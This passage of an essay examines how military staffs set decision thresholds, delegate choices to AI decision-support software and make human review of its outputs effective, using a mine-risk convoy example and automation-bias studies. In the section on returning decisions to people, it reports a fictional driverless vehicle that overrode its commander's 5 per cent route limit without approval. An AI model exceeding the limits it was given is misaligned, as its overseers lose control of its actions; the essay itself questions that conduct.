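Organisations seldom write these losses down. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) looked for weather-related decisions with explicit cost formulas, found none, and had to make up plausible ones.

DeWees and colleagues show how a commander could check whether a set of scores reflects their preferences. In their example, destroying an enemy aircraft carrier scores 1,000 points and losing a fighter jet scores −500. If those scores are right, the commander should be indifferent between destroying one carrier without loss and destroying two carriers but losing two jets, because both outcomes total 1,000 points. A commander who strongly prefers one of these outcomes should change the scores. If they prefer the outcome without losses, the score for losing a jet has to be lower than −500.

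The check assumes that losses simply add up, so the second lost jet matters as much as the first. That may be wrong for a convoy with two ambulances, because losing the second would leave no ambulance to carry the wounded.

The convoy's staff could also work backwards from the threshold to the loss from a strike. If the commander can't decide between driving on and detouring when the chance of a mine is 2 per cent, the implied loss from a strike is 10 / 0.02 = 500 units, the same as fifty detours. The staff can then ask whether a strike is that bad. If the commander finds the comparison absurd, either the 2 per cent threshold or the commander's view of how bad a strike is has to change.

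Doctors often set such thresholds by intuition. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want near certainty before starting a very toxic treatment. There is no agreed way to measure these thresholds. They vary between doctors and change as the patient gets better or worse, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*.

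A staff can infer people's preferences from their past choices instead of asking for them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) calls preferences inferred from choices *revealed* and those that people report *stated*. Suppose a commander has usually driven on when the chance of a strike was 3 per cent and detoured when it was 6 per cent. If a detour counts as a loss of 10, the implied loss from a strike is between about 170 and 330. But the commander may have driven on because there was no fuel for the detour, in which case the choice would be little evidence of the value placed on a driver's life.

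### Objections to a single scale

DeWees and colleagues accept that a common scale assigns a value to both life and a military objective. Some philosophers doubt that such a scale exists. Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

A small improvement to one option can show whether a commander who can't choose between two options considers them equal. Suppose the commander can't choose between a risk to the drivers on the northern road and another hungry day for the town. If the two were equal, making the southern trip ten minutes shorter would settle the matter. If the commander is still as torn as before, they were not equal, and no pair of numbers represents the commander's view. This is a problem for the carrier check, which could give the same result for a torn commander as for an indifferent one. It is also a problem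 for expected utility, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof assumes that a person can rank any two outcomes or call them equal.

Even people who accept a common scale may give different numbers when a question is reworded, as in the experiment with 600 lives. A staff might ask how long a delay the commander would accept to spare a driver, and later how much time a shortcut would have to save to justify risking one. If the answers imply losses of 200 and 600, the staff should record the range rather than pick the more convenient number.

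Points also work badly for legal prohibitions. Suppose a planning tool includes the option of forcing prisoners of war to walk ahead of the trucks and find the mines. The Third Geneva Convention treats mine removal as dangerous work, which prisoners may do only as volunteers. If the tool subtracts 500 points for breaking this rule, it will recommend breaking it whenever the benefit to the town exceeds 500 points. An infinite penalty doesn't solve the problem, because every option with any chance of a breach would then be infinitely bad, and the tool could not rank those options.

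It is better to remove forbidden options before scoring the rest. Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for this, since they say people have to specify both positive objectives and "negative limits, or rules of engagement". DeWees and colleagues expect a formal model of a leader's trade-offs to reflect that leader's values better than the most careful rules of engagement would. That may be true of how much risk to accept, but a commander can't authorise something illegal, whatever their values. Some rules, including part of the law on attacks, require people to weigh harms, so the staff needs a lawyer to say which prohibitions are absolute.

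### Thresholds nobody in the headquarters chose

A developer often has to choose a threshold before any commander sees the software. Suppose the screen colours a segment red only if the chance of a mine is above 50 per cent. The segment with a 27 per cent chance then looks safe, although the convoy should avoid it. If a detour counts as a loss of 10, a 50 per cent threshold is right only if a strike counts as a loss of 20. Fifty per cent is a common default, and the developer probably did not mean to imply that a strike is only twice as bad as a detour.

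Published measures of a model's usefulness may not reveal the problem. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* reports the value its forecasts would have had if each user had picked the best of the thresholds tested, and states that this is not the value they would have with a threshold chosen beforehand. A headquarters that sees such a figure in a sales brochure should ask which threshold the delivered software uses. The screen should show the probability and the threshold, and the commander should be able to change the threshold.

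Software can also set the weights. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) wanted to compare very large numbers of simulated cases without asking a person to weigh the ethics of each one. They tried three formulas on two invented scenarios. The first scored 15 and 4 on the two attributes, and the second scored 8 and 10.

| Formula's basis | Weights | First scenario | Second scenario |
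|---|---|---|---|
| How evenly each attribute's variability is spread across the scenarios | 0.54 and 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| How far the simulation departs from an expert's expectations | 0.07 and 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| How each attribute's spread compares with that of the other | 0.50 and 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

The second formula reverses the ranking, so the choice of formula largely determines the answer. It is also the only one that uses human judgement. It gives an attribute more weight the more the simulation differs from what the expert expected, so the weight reflects the expert's surprise more than the attribute's importance.

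Akay and colleagues also argue that casualties should get less weight if they are high in every scenario, because they don't help to tell the scenarios apart. That is reasonable for ranking those scenarios, but it would be a bad reason to care less about casualties when someone proposes a plan with far fewer, or when the commander is deciding whether to launch the operation at all.

### Why write the numbers down anyway

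Defenders of explicit values reply that every choice implies a trade-off, whether or not anyone states it. A commander who detours at 27 per cent and drives on at 3.5 per cent is treating a strike as a loss of between about 37 and 287 units. Refusing to name a figure makes it harder for the drivers or a higher headquarters to object.

This reply shows why a record is useful, though not that a life has a price or that the commander had one in mind. If the same commander later detours at 1 per cent with a similar convoy, the implied loss is at least 1,000, and somebody can ask what changed. Unless there is a good answer, such as passengers in the trucks, one group of drivers faced a greater risk for no reason.

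The staff often doesn't need an exact figure. At 27 per cent, the detour is better for any loss above 37, so an officer who says 100 and another who says 1,000 can agree on the route. At 3.5 per cent, the detour is better only for losses above 287, so the commander whose two answers implied losses of 200 and 600 would have to think harder or order a survey. Working out where the choice changes also helps people who reject a common scale, since they can ask whether they would stand by the decision without first agreeing on what a life is worth.

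### Setting values in advance

Akay and colleagues write that people can state their values before the software generates options, afterwards, or in repeated rounds. People who state them beforehand do so without knowing exactly what choice they will face.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) analyse mathematically when a person should hand decisions to an AI system whose values may differ from their own. Handing over every possible decision is rational only if the system's values are nearly identical to the person's, but handing over one kind of decision can be rational even if their values differ considerably, because the system may have better information.

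For example, suppose the routing software is set to count a mine strike as a loss of 80 units, but the commander counts it as 100. The software's threshold is then 12.5 per cent instead of 10, so it chooses wrongly only when the chance of a mine is between those figures. By the commander's values, each such mistake adds at most 2.5 units to the expected loss. If the software's estimates of the danger are much better than the staff's, letting it choose may still reduce the total loss.

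That argument depends on the software choosing only between driving on and detouring. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a more capable system can also change which decisions arise. If routing software could cancel engineer surveys or take trucks from a hospital, it would make choices for which nobody had checked its values. Their analysis also assumes that both sides maximise expected utility consistently, which they admit is rarely true in practice.

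Other researchers have tried to copy a person's values into software. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe a programme on triage, the sorting of casualties for treatment, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The researchers measured each medic's values, for instance how far the medic favoured patients from their own unit or patients who were not to blame for the situation, and then set an AI system to match them. In a study with 64 military medical staff, those who had to choose between a matched system and an unadjusted one chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time.

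This is evidence that people prefer to delegate to a system that shares their priorities. It doesn't show that they would have delegated if they could have refused both systems, or that those priorities were good. The correlation between matching and trust was also weak, at about 0.2. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes similar trials by the British defence laboratory in October 2025, but gives no results.

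A single setting can determine who gets treated first. *ALIGN* (2025) gives a language model a case in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft are both injured, the thief more severely. The model normally chooses to treat the thief first, but when the researchers set it to give high weight to moral desert, it chose the other person. A patient would have good reason to object if that setting came from one medic's answers to a questionnaire.

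Setting values in advance is easiest to defend for a choice that comes up often, has known consequences and affects the same people each time. The choice about the flagged segment may qualify if the commander has seen the threshold, the drivers know how much risk it allows, and the software has no other powers.

### When the decision should go back to a person

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route, puts concealment ahead of speed, and instructs the vehicle to report back if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 per cent, so it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's request for approval doesn't get through,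 so it takes the longer way without permission. The commander's approval comes only when the vehicle is already partway round.

Hepworth and colleagues see this as the kind of initiative a commander would want from a human subordinate. The vehicle exceeded its limit by just over a minute on an hour's journey, and stopping could have killed the patient. But the commander had never said what to do without radio contact, so the software decided which limit to relax. The commander should have added an instruction such as "If you can't reach me, accept up to 10 per cent, and beyond that go back to the medic."

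In the convoy example, several changes should cancel the setting made in advance and return the choice to the commander or an officer with the commander's authority.

| Change | Why the old setting no longer fits |
|---|---|
| A bridge closes, and the only detour left costs 40 units | The threshold rises to 40 per cent, so the software would send trucks over a segment with a 27 per cent chance of a mine |
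| Twenty passengers join the convoy | The loss of 100 did not include them |
| A flood moves the soil | A score of 0.27 may no longer mean 27 per cent |
| Villagers start walking beside the trucks | Nobody scored the harm to them |
| The software can keep one limit only by breaking another | Nobody said which limit matters more |

The bridge is the most troubling case, because the software would be applying the rule correctly. Driving on may be right if people in the town are starving, but the commander should make that choice knowingly and tell the drivers.

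A close call is a better reason to have engineers survey the route than to wake the commander. When the probability is near the threshold, both options have nearly the same expected loss, so choosing the wrong one adds little to that loss, provided the values and the probability are sound. More information is worth most at that point. If a detour loses 10 units and a mine strike loses 100, a perfect survey is worth 9 units when the chance of a mine is 10 per cent, more than at any other probability.

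## Human review before action

Once a commander has set a threshold, software can sort road segments into those to avoid and those to drive. Many headquarters would still want an officer to look at the result before any truck moves. In *human review*, a person with the authority to reject a machine-learning output checks it before anyone acts on it. Most rules that call for human judgement in military AI concern weapons and give little guidance on how to make a review work.

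### What the rules require

The law of armed conflict requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. They must also judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a set of observations from the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats these as judgements that only people can make. Officers may use software to inform these judgements, because the law calls for assessing information from all available sources. For the same reason, relying on one system's output alone would probably not be enough.

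Choosing which road a food convoy takes is not an attack, so the rules on attacks don't govern that choice. Armed forces also have a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in their operations, but that duty doesn't specify who should check a mine map.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the best-known policy on human judgement, is narrower still. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 text excludes unarmed vehicles and any system that isn't a weapon system, so it doesn't cover the convoy's mine model or a driverless supply truck. In its summary of the directive, the department also lists a requirement that people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons do so with appropriate care.

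The text of the 2023 directive may no longer be current. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline for the update in early September. Anyone who has to comply with the directive should look for a newer version. The memorandum also ordered a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, which could apply to decision support directly. It requires the AI that agencies adopt to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. This is a weaker requirement than review before action, because a staff could meet it by switching off a faulty model after the first truck hit a mine.

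Liang (2026) observes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to supply one in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require weapon systems to let human operators supervise them, give those operators adequate monitoring data, and include ways to intervene and take manual control. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Allies use other wording. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, there are three formulations among Australia's coalition partners, so an officer in a multinational headquarters may have to satisfy more than one.

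Analysts also disagree about which software should count as part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update. The CSIS definition would apply the weapons rules to some decision-support software, but not to a tool that maps mines for a food convoy.

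International texts differ in the same way. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is voluntary but covers military AI in general, including decision support. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes the declaration's call for states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". A UN expert group on autonomous weapons included similar wording in a provisional text of May 2025, but that text covers only weapons.

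In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This understanding, published by the White House, does not cover other military decisions, such as how to route a convoy.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict on attacks | Binding | Yes, because it binds the people who decide, whatever software they use |
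| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Binding within the US Department of Defense | No, only weapon systems |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Voluntary | Yes |
| UN expert group's text, May 2025 | Provisional | No, only autonomous weapons |
| US-Chinese understanding, November 2024 | Published, voluntary | Only for the decision to use nuclear weapons |

None of these rules requires the convoy's staff to have an officer check each flag. The check is therefore worth doing only if it improves the decision, which depends on how people respond to a machine's output.

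### Vincennes and the Patriots

People can rely on an automated system too much or too little. Relying on it too much is called *automation bias*, and it takes two forms. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice, as when a convoy detours around a stretch of road the system flagged, although engineers cleared it that morning. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when a driver notices fresh digging but carries on because the map shows no flag there. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting an automated system's advice more than its reliability warrants, as when an officer ignores every flag after three false ones.

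On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. An operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. The ship was already fighting Iranian boats, and the crew expected an air attack. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected that output. However, the crew seem to have misread correct data more than they considered and rejected it.

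In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile. British investigators found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the battery's crew had waited. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter.

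A general instruction to trust the machine more might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, but it would have made the Patriot crews perform worse. An instruction to trust it less would have had the opposite effects. A reviewer is useful only if they reject wrong outputs more often than right ones, and neither instruction helps them do that.

Both cases are also poor guides to how often such errors happen, because people study them, like the Bay of Pigs, for what went wrong. In experiments, researchers can also count the times when nothing went wrong.

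### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. The two types differed in the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After practicing on five aircraft with feedback, each cadet classified ten more, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The cadet then received advice that the researchers attributed either to an AI algorithm or to a human analyst, and described either as extensively tested or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could keep the first answer or change it. In some rounds, the cadets got no advice and could not change their answers.

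In an earlier survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. For their comparison group, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These appear to be percentages of all such trials, including those where the advice was right. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. These estimates are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often a reviewer will accept a bad recommendation.

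Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was a machine made almost no difference. Neither factor had a clear effect among the young civilians.

The researchers suggest that training explains the cadets' better results, but concede that they can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were already better at the task. In the practice rounds they got 77 per cent of the aircraft right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, which is about what they would get by guessing between two possible answers. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. The statistical adjustment included the practice scores, but a score on five aircraft is a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may not have removed the whole effect.

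The samples differed in other ways. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered in May 2025. The cadets were all at one American institution, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. None of them was a serving officer making decisions with a tired staff and under time pressure.

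The reported figures for algorithm aversion are weaker evidence than they appear. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and the researchers conclude that people discount good advice more readily than they accept bad advice. But the cadets' figure is a share of 516 trials. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44 per cent of all rounds, there would be about 519 easier rounds with advice in total. The count therefore seems to include cadets who rejected nothing, because their first answer already agreed with the advice and they kept it. The researchers also warn that the measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

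The experiment also did not cover errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. This is a serious gap for a mine map, where most segments are unflagged and the deadliest mistake is to stop looking at them.

In the full sample of 9,000, people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background over-relied on it most, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. If the same holds for soldiers, a one-hour introduction to a planning tool could leave reviewers more credulous than no introduction. It is unclear where the many people who have now used chatbots daily for years fit in this pattern.

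### When the reviewer has nothing to check against

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much heavier reliance. Participants watched a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, and had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire a simulated drone missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and when it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent on their first answers to about 50 per cent on their final ones.

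The contrast with the cadets is large, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say for certain why. It seems important that the cadets could look at the aircraft and the guide and see for themselves who was right. In Holbrook's experiment the marks were gone, so people had only a fading memory to weigh against a confident adviser. An officer who has only the model's own picture of the road is closer to the position of the people in Holbrook's experiment.

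Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. After two hundred correct flags, an officer has learned that checking them is a waste of time. In a district with very few mines, nearly every flag is false, so the officer gets used to dismissing them.

Time pressure also affects how people use AI help. Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kind was most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the system used the help differently from those who didn't. A display that worked well in an unhurried trial may therefore be the wrong one when soldiers have to decide quickly.

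*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options.

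Human review takes time and can make results less accurate. Suppose a mine-detection model classifies 90 of 100 segments correctly, while an officer working alone classifies 80 correctly. If the officer overrules the model whenever they disagree, the final result is 80 correct, ten fewer than the model alone. However, most of the experiments behind this finding counted every error equally and gave the reviewer and the model much the same material. They don't show what happens when the reviewer has information unavailable to the model, such as what a farmer told the last patrol.

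### What a review does to a hundred flags

Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 road segments flagged by the convoy's model, of which 27 are mined, as in the district described earlier. One has independent survey data, such as the engineers' notes from the past month, and rejects 80 per cent of the false flags and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the true ones. The other sees only the picture that the model used, and rejects 30 per cent of the false flags and 5 per cent of the true ones.

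If *p* is the share of flags that are true, *t* the share of true flags rejected and *f* the share of false flags rejected, the share of surviving flags that are true is

p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

For the first reviewer this is 0.27 × 0.9 / (0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.2), or about 62 per cent. For the second it is about 33 per cent. A reviewer who rejected flags at random would leave it at 27 per cent, however many they rejected. A high rejection rate is therefore not evidence of careful review, and the relevant measure is the gap between *f* and *t*.

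The table adds the losses from the earlier example, which are 10 units for each detour and 100 or 1,000 for each strike. It assumes that the convoy would otherwise have to pass all 100 segments, that it detours around every segment still flagged after review, and that it hits every mine on a segment cleared by mistake.

| | No review | Reviewer with survey data | Reviewer with the model's picture |
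|---|---|---|---|
| True flags that survive | 27 | 24.3 | 25.65 |
| False flags that survive | 73 | 14.6 | 51.1 |
| Share of surviving flags that are true | 27% | 62% | 33% |
| Mined segments cleared by mistake | 0 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| Total loss if a strike costs 100 | 1,000 | 659 | 903 |
| Total loss if a strike costs 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,089 | 2,118 |

If a mine strike counts as a loss of 100 units, the better-informed reviewer saves 341 units and the other saves fewer than 100. If it counts as 1,000, both reviewers increase the total loss, and the better-informed one increases it more by clearing more segments. The results differ because the higher loss lowers the decision threshold from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. About 4.4 per cent of the 61 segments that the better-informed reviewer clears are mined, which is below the first threshold but well above the second.

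The first reviewer breaks even at a strike loss of about 226 units. Above that, a commander shouldn't let anyone clear a road on this evidence alone. The review can still be useful if segments with rejected flags go to engineers for a quick inspection rather than straight to the drivers. From the informed reviewer's list, the engineers would learn that 61 segments are probably clear and that the other 39 are hardly worth inspecting unless there is no other route.

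The review also can't find mines that the model missed. A model that correctly flags 27 mined segments, 90 per cent of the total, misses about three among nearly 1,400 unflagged segments. Reviewing flags can only remove warnings, and the informed reviewer removes some correct ones, so the number of mined segments shown as clear rises from about three to nearly six. Reducing that number requires someone to check unflagged road, perhaps a random sample or the culverts and junctions where local engineers would expect mines.

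### What a reviewer needs

The two reviewers in the example may be equally clever, but they differ mainly in that one has independent evidence that can contradict the picture. The ICRC likewise recommends designing systems so that users can cross-check an output against another source. A staff can apply this before appointing a reviewer by asking what information the reviewer will have that was not available to the model. If there is none, the officer's time is probably better spent telephoning a patrol to get some.

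Time also limits review. If checking one segment against the engineers' notes takes ten minutes, checking 100 takes nearly 17 hours. An officer with four hours can check 24 properly. If the officer glances at the other 76 and does as well on them as the reviewer with only the picture, about 37 per cent of the flags kept after review will be true, compared with 62 per cent if all 100 are checked properly. In both cases, the report to the commander would show 100 flags reviewed.

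Reviewing fewer items is usually better than rushing through all of them. If the commander's preferred road has 12 flagged segments, checking those takes two hours and the rest can wait. The ICRC wants armed forces to preserve time for deliberation, and points out that soldiers already recognise slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties. The ICRC is concerned with attacks, the subject of most reporting on AI in Gaza and Iran, but convoy planners can also lose the time their software saves if they respond by setting an earlier deadline.

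A competent reviewer can do the task without the model. The civilians who scored 52 per cent in practice could not have reviewed the model's outputs, however much time they had. A headquarters can estimate *f* and *t* by testing a reviewer on flagged segments that engineers have already inspected, without showing the reviewer the engineers' findings. A reviewer who wrongly rejects none of 20 true flags could still have an error rate of up to about 14 per cent on such flags, so it makes sense to keep adding cases over several weeks.

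Such skill fades when software does the routine work. The Senate draft that Liang describes would have the Pentagon assess how the use of AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". Airports handle a related problem by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows who is missing things. During an exercise, a convoy staff could add a few segments with known mines to the map and leave them unflagged, but it should never do so on a map that drivers will use.

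Rules that give a reviewer authority to refuse must also state what happens if the review isn't finished in time. Suppose a model has cleared a road for a food convoy. If the trucks leave at five unless the reviewer objects, and the reviewer has checked only half the road by then, the convoy relies on the model's output for the rest. If the trucks need the reviewer's signature, they wait until the review is finished. Either rule may be right, depending on how urgently the town needs food, but the commander should choose one beforehand. The reviewer should also be able to answer "I can't tell" and send the question to the engineers, since having to choose between approving and rejecting pushes people to approve what they don't understand.

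Human review gets harder as software combines more steps. In a report commissioned by the ICRC, Arthur Holland Michel warns that when one system merges analyses that separate people used to do, the user's role can shrink to accepting or refusing a finished plan. It is better to let an officer reject one doubtful bridge in a movement order than to make them sign or reject the whole order, including its route, escorts and timings.

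Finally, disagreeing with the model must not harm the reviewer more than agreeing with it. An officer who clears a flagged road has personally overruled a warning if a truck then hits a mine, whereas leaving a false flag in place delays the food by a day and nobody asks why. Suppose the first outcome would hurt the officer's career 500 times as much as the second. The officer will then clear a segment only if the chance of a mine is below 0.2 per cent, whatever threshold the commander set, and nearly every false flag will remain.

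The reviewer can also feel pressure to let the trucks through, if the commander has promised the town its food by Friday and the model shows the road as clear. Kahn and colleagues mention research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. Letting an output stand feels like inaction, so a reviewer who expects to be judged will tend to leave the model's answer alone, whether it is too cautious or too bold.

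A commander can counter the pressure to approve outputs by requiring officers to write a line explaining each approval, just as they do for each rejection. It also helps if the commander publicly backs the first reasonable refusal that turns out to have been unnecessary, because the rest of the staff will remember how it was handled.

### Whether review only shifts the blame

Some critics think that human review mainly protects the organisation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, so requiring oversight makes a faulty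 system look acceptable and lets the officials who bought it escape scrutiny.

Much of the evidence above supports them. A reviewer who sees only the picture the model used raises the accuracy of the flags from 27 to 33 per cent, which is too small a gain to justify the reassurance that "an officer checks every one". That reassurance can also do harm if it leads the headquarters to cancel an engineer survey, which is a better check than the review.

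The ICRC accepts that complex systems make it harder to hold particular people to account, and the law doesn't remove this problem. Someone still has to answer for the result. Commanders and planners are responsible too, but the person who took the final action is the easiest to identify.

When soldiers follow standing procedures that call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting error to the senior people who wrote the procedures rather than to automation bias in the operator. The Patriot crews fit this description rather well. Their training taught them to trust the system and left them very little time to do otherwise.

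Defenders of review can fairly answer that Green's argument is about bad reviews. In the worked example, the informed reviewer cuts the loss by a third when a strike counts as a loss of 100, so the review does more than shift blame. Review can also have benefits that accuracy figures don't measure. The drivers may accept a risk more readily if a person who knows the road has assessed it, and a reviewer may notice that the model was predicting the wrong thing.

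The earlier question of who could have stopped each choice is also a fair test of a review. An officer with the engineers' notes, two hours and a commander who accepts refusals could have stopped a bad choice, so it is fair to ask that officer to explain a mistake. If the officer had only two minutes per segment and the model's own picture, and so could not have stopped it, whoever designed the job should explain the mistake.

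If a headquarters can't provide the first kind of review, it is better to say so than to pretend otherwise. The commander can approve the model for that road with its known error rate, and state in the order that nobody has checked the individual flags. The drivers then know what they are relying on and will probably watch the verge more closely.

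## Recording and auditing decisions in use

An order stating that nobody checked the individual flags is a small record of a decision, but someone who reviews the convoy a month later needs more. By then the vendor may have updated the model, the officer who approved the route may have a new post, and everyone will know whether the trucks arrived.

### What a reviewer needs

| Item | In the convoy's case | What a reviewer can check |
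|---|---|---|
| Question asked | "Can ten loaded trucks use the northern road on Thursday?" | Whether the model predicted this or something else |
| Model version and settings | Version 4.2, trained on data up to October, red above 10 per cent | Whether a fault found later affects this decision |
| Output as shown | A screenshot with segment 31 in red and a score of 0.27 | What the officer actually saw |
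| Other evidence | The engineers' notes from Monday, but no call to the last patrol | Whether anything independent could have contradicted the model |
| Who accepted or changed it | The chief engineer cleared segment 31 | Who could have stopped the choice |
| Time taken | 14:10 to 14:22 | Whether a real check was possible |
| Reasons | "We probed the whole segment on Monday" | Whether the choice made sense at the time |
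| Result | Ten trucks passed, and nobody inspected the segment afterwards | What the headquarters learned, and what it still doesn't know |

The record should include a screenshot of the output because running the model again may not reproduce what the user saw. A language model can give a different answer to the same request, and the screen may have shown only a colour where the database holds a number. The record should also name the component that produced the output, because the platform's name is too vague. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes an official who said that the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

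Software can automatically save the model version, the output and the times. People have to write down the question and their reasons before the decision is carried out, because hindsight will affect anything they write later. A reviewer can also reduce hindsight by judging the recorded decision before looking at the result.

Spending two minutes writing a reason for each of 12 flagged segments adds 24 minutes to a two-hour review, which is probably worth it. Nobody will write reasons for 900 unflagged segments, so the automatic log has to be the record for those. If the headquarters uses the records mainly to punish people, officers will protect themselves with useless entries like "reviewed all available information", which are easier to fake than a reason that names a source and a day.

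### Outcomes nobody sees

The convoy's staff never learns whether the roads it avoids would have been safe, just as a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans.

In the district used earlier, the model flags 67 of 1,000 segments, including 18 of the 20 that are mined. If the trucks avoid all 67, results come only from the other 933 segments, which contain two mines. If another model flags 200 segments, including the same 18, its users face the same two mines but make 133 more needless detours, a loss of 1,330 units at 10 units each. A reviewer who counts only mine strikes would rate the two models as equally good.

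Engineers can reveal the difference by inspecting a random sample of the avoided segments. In a sample of 20, they would find about five mines on average with the first model and about two with the second.

Missed mines are harder to count. A truck can pass over a mine without setting it off, so a safe trip doesn't prove that the road was clear. If engineers inspect 300 random unflagged segments and find nothing, the true share of those with mines could still be as high as 1 per cent, nearly five times what the model's test results imply. A clean sample of this size can therefore show that the model isn't failing badly, but not that it is performing as well as it did in testing. Engineers may prefer to inspect culverts and junctions, where they expect mines, but they can't apply the rate they find there to the whole road.

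An organisation that doesn't look for its errors will report few of them. On 1 April 2018, a US airstrike near El Buur in Somalia killed a woman and a child. US Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians, and corrected this a year later, as The Intercept (2019) reported. According to The Intercept (2020), the command maintained that these were the only two civilian casualties of hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade. But its internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone alleging that US and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

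Allegations can be false, and allies may have carried out some of those attacks, but a count of two is reassuring only if the command investigated thoroughly. Outside groups sometimes investigate what a command has not. In August 2026 the monitoring group Airwars reported that the Pentagon had acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025. Airwars had documented the bombing campaign strike by strike before the Pentagon made this admission (Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026)).

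### Maven and speed

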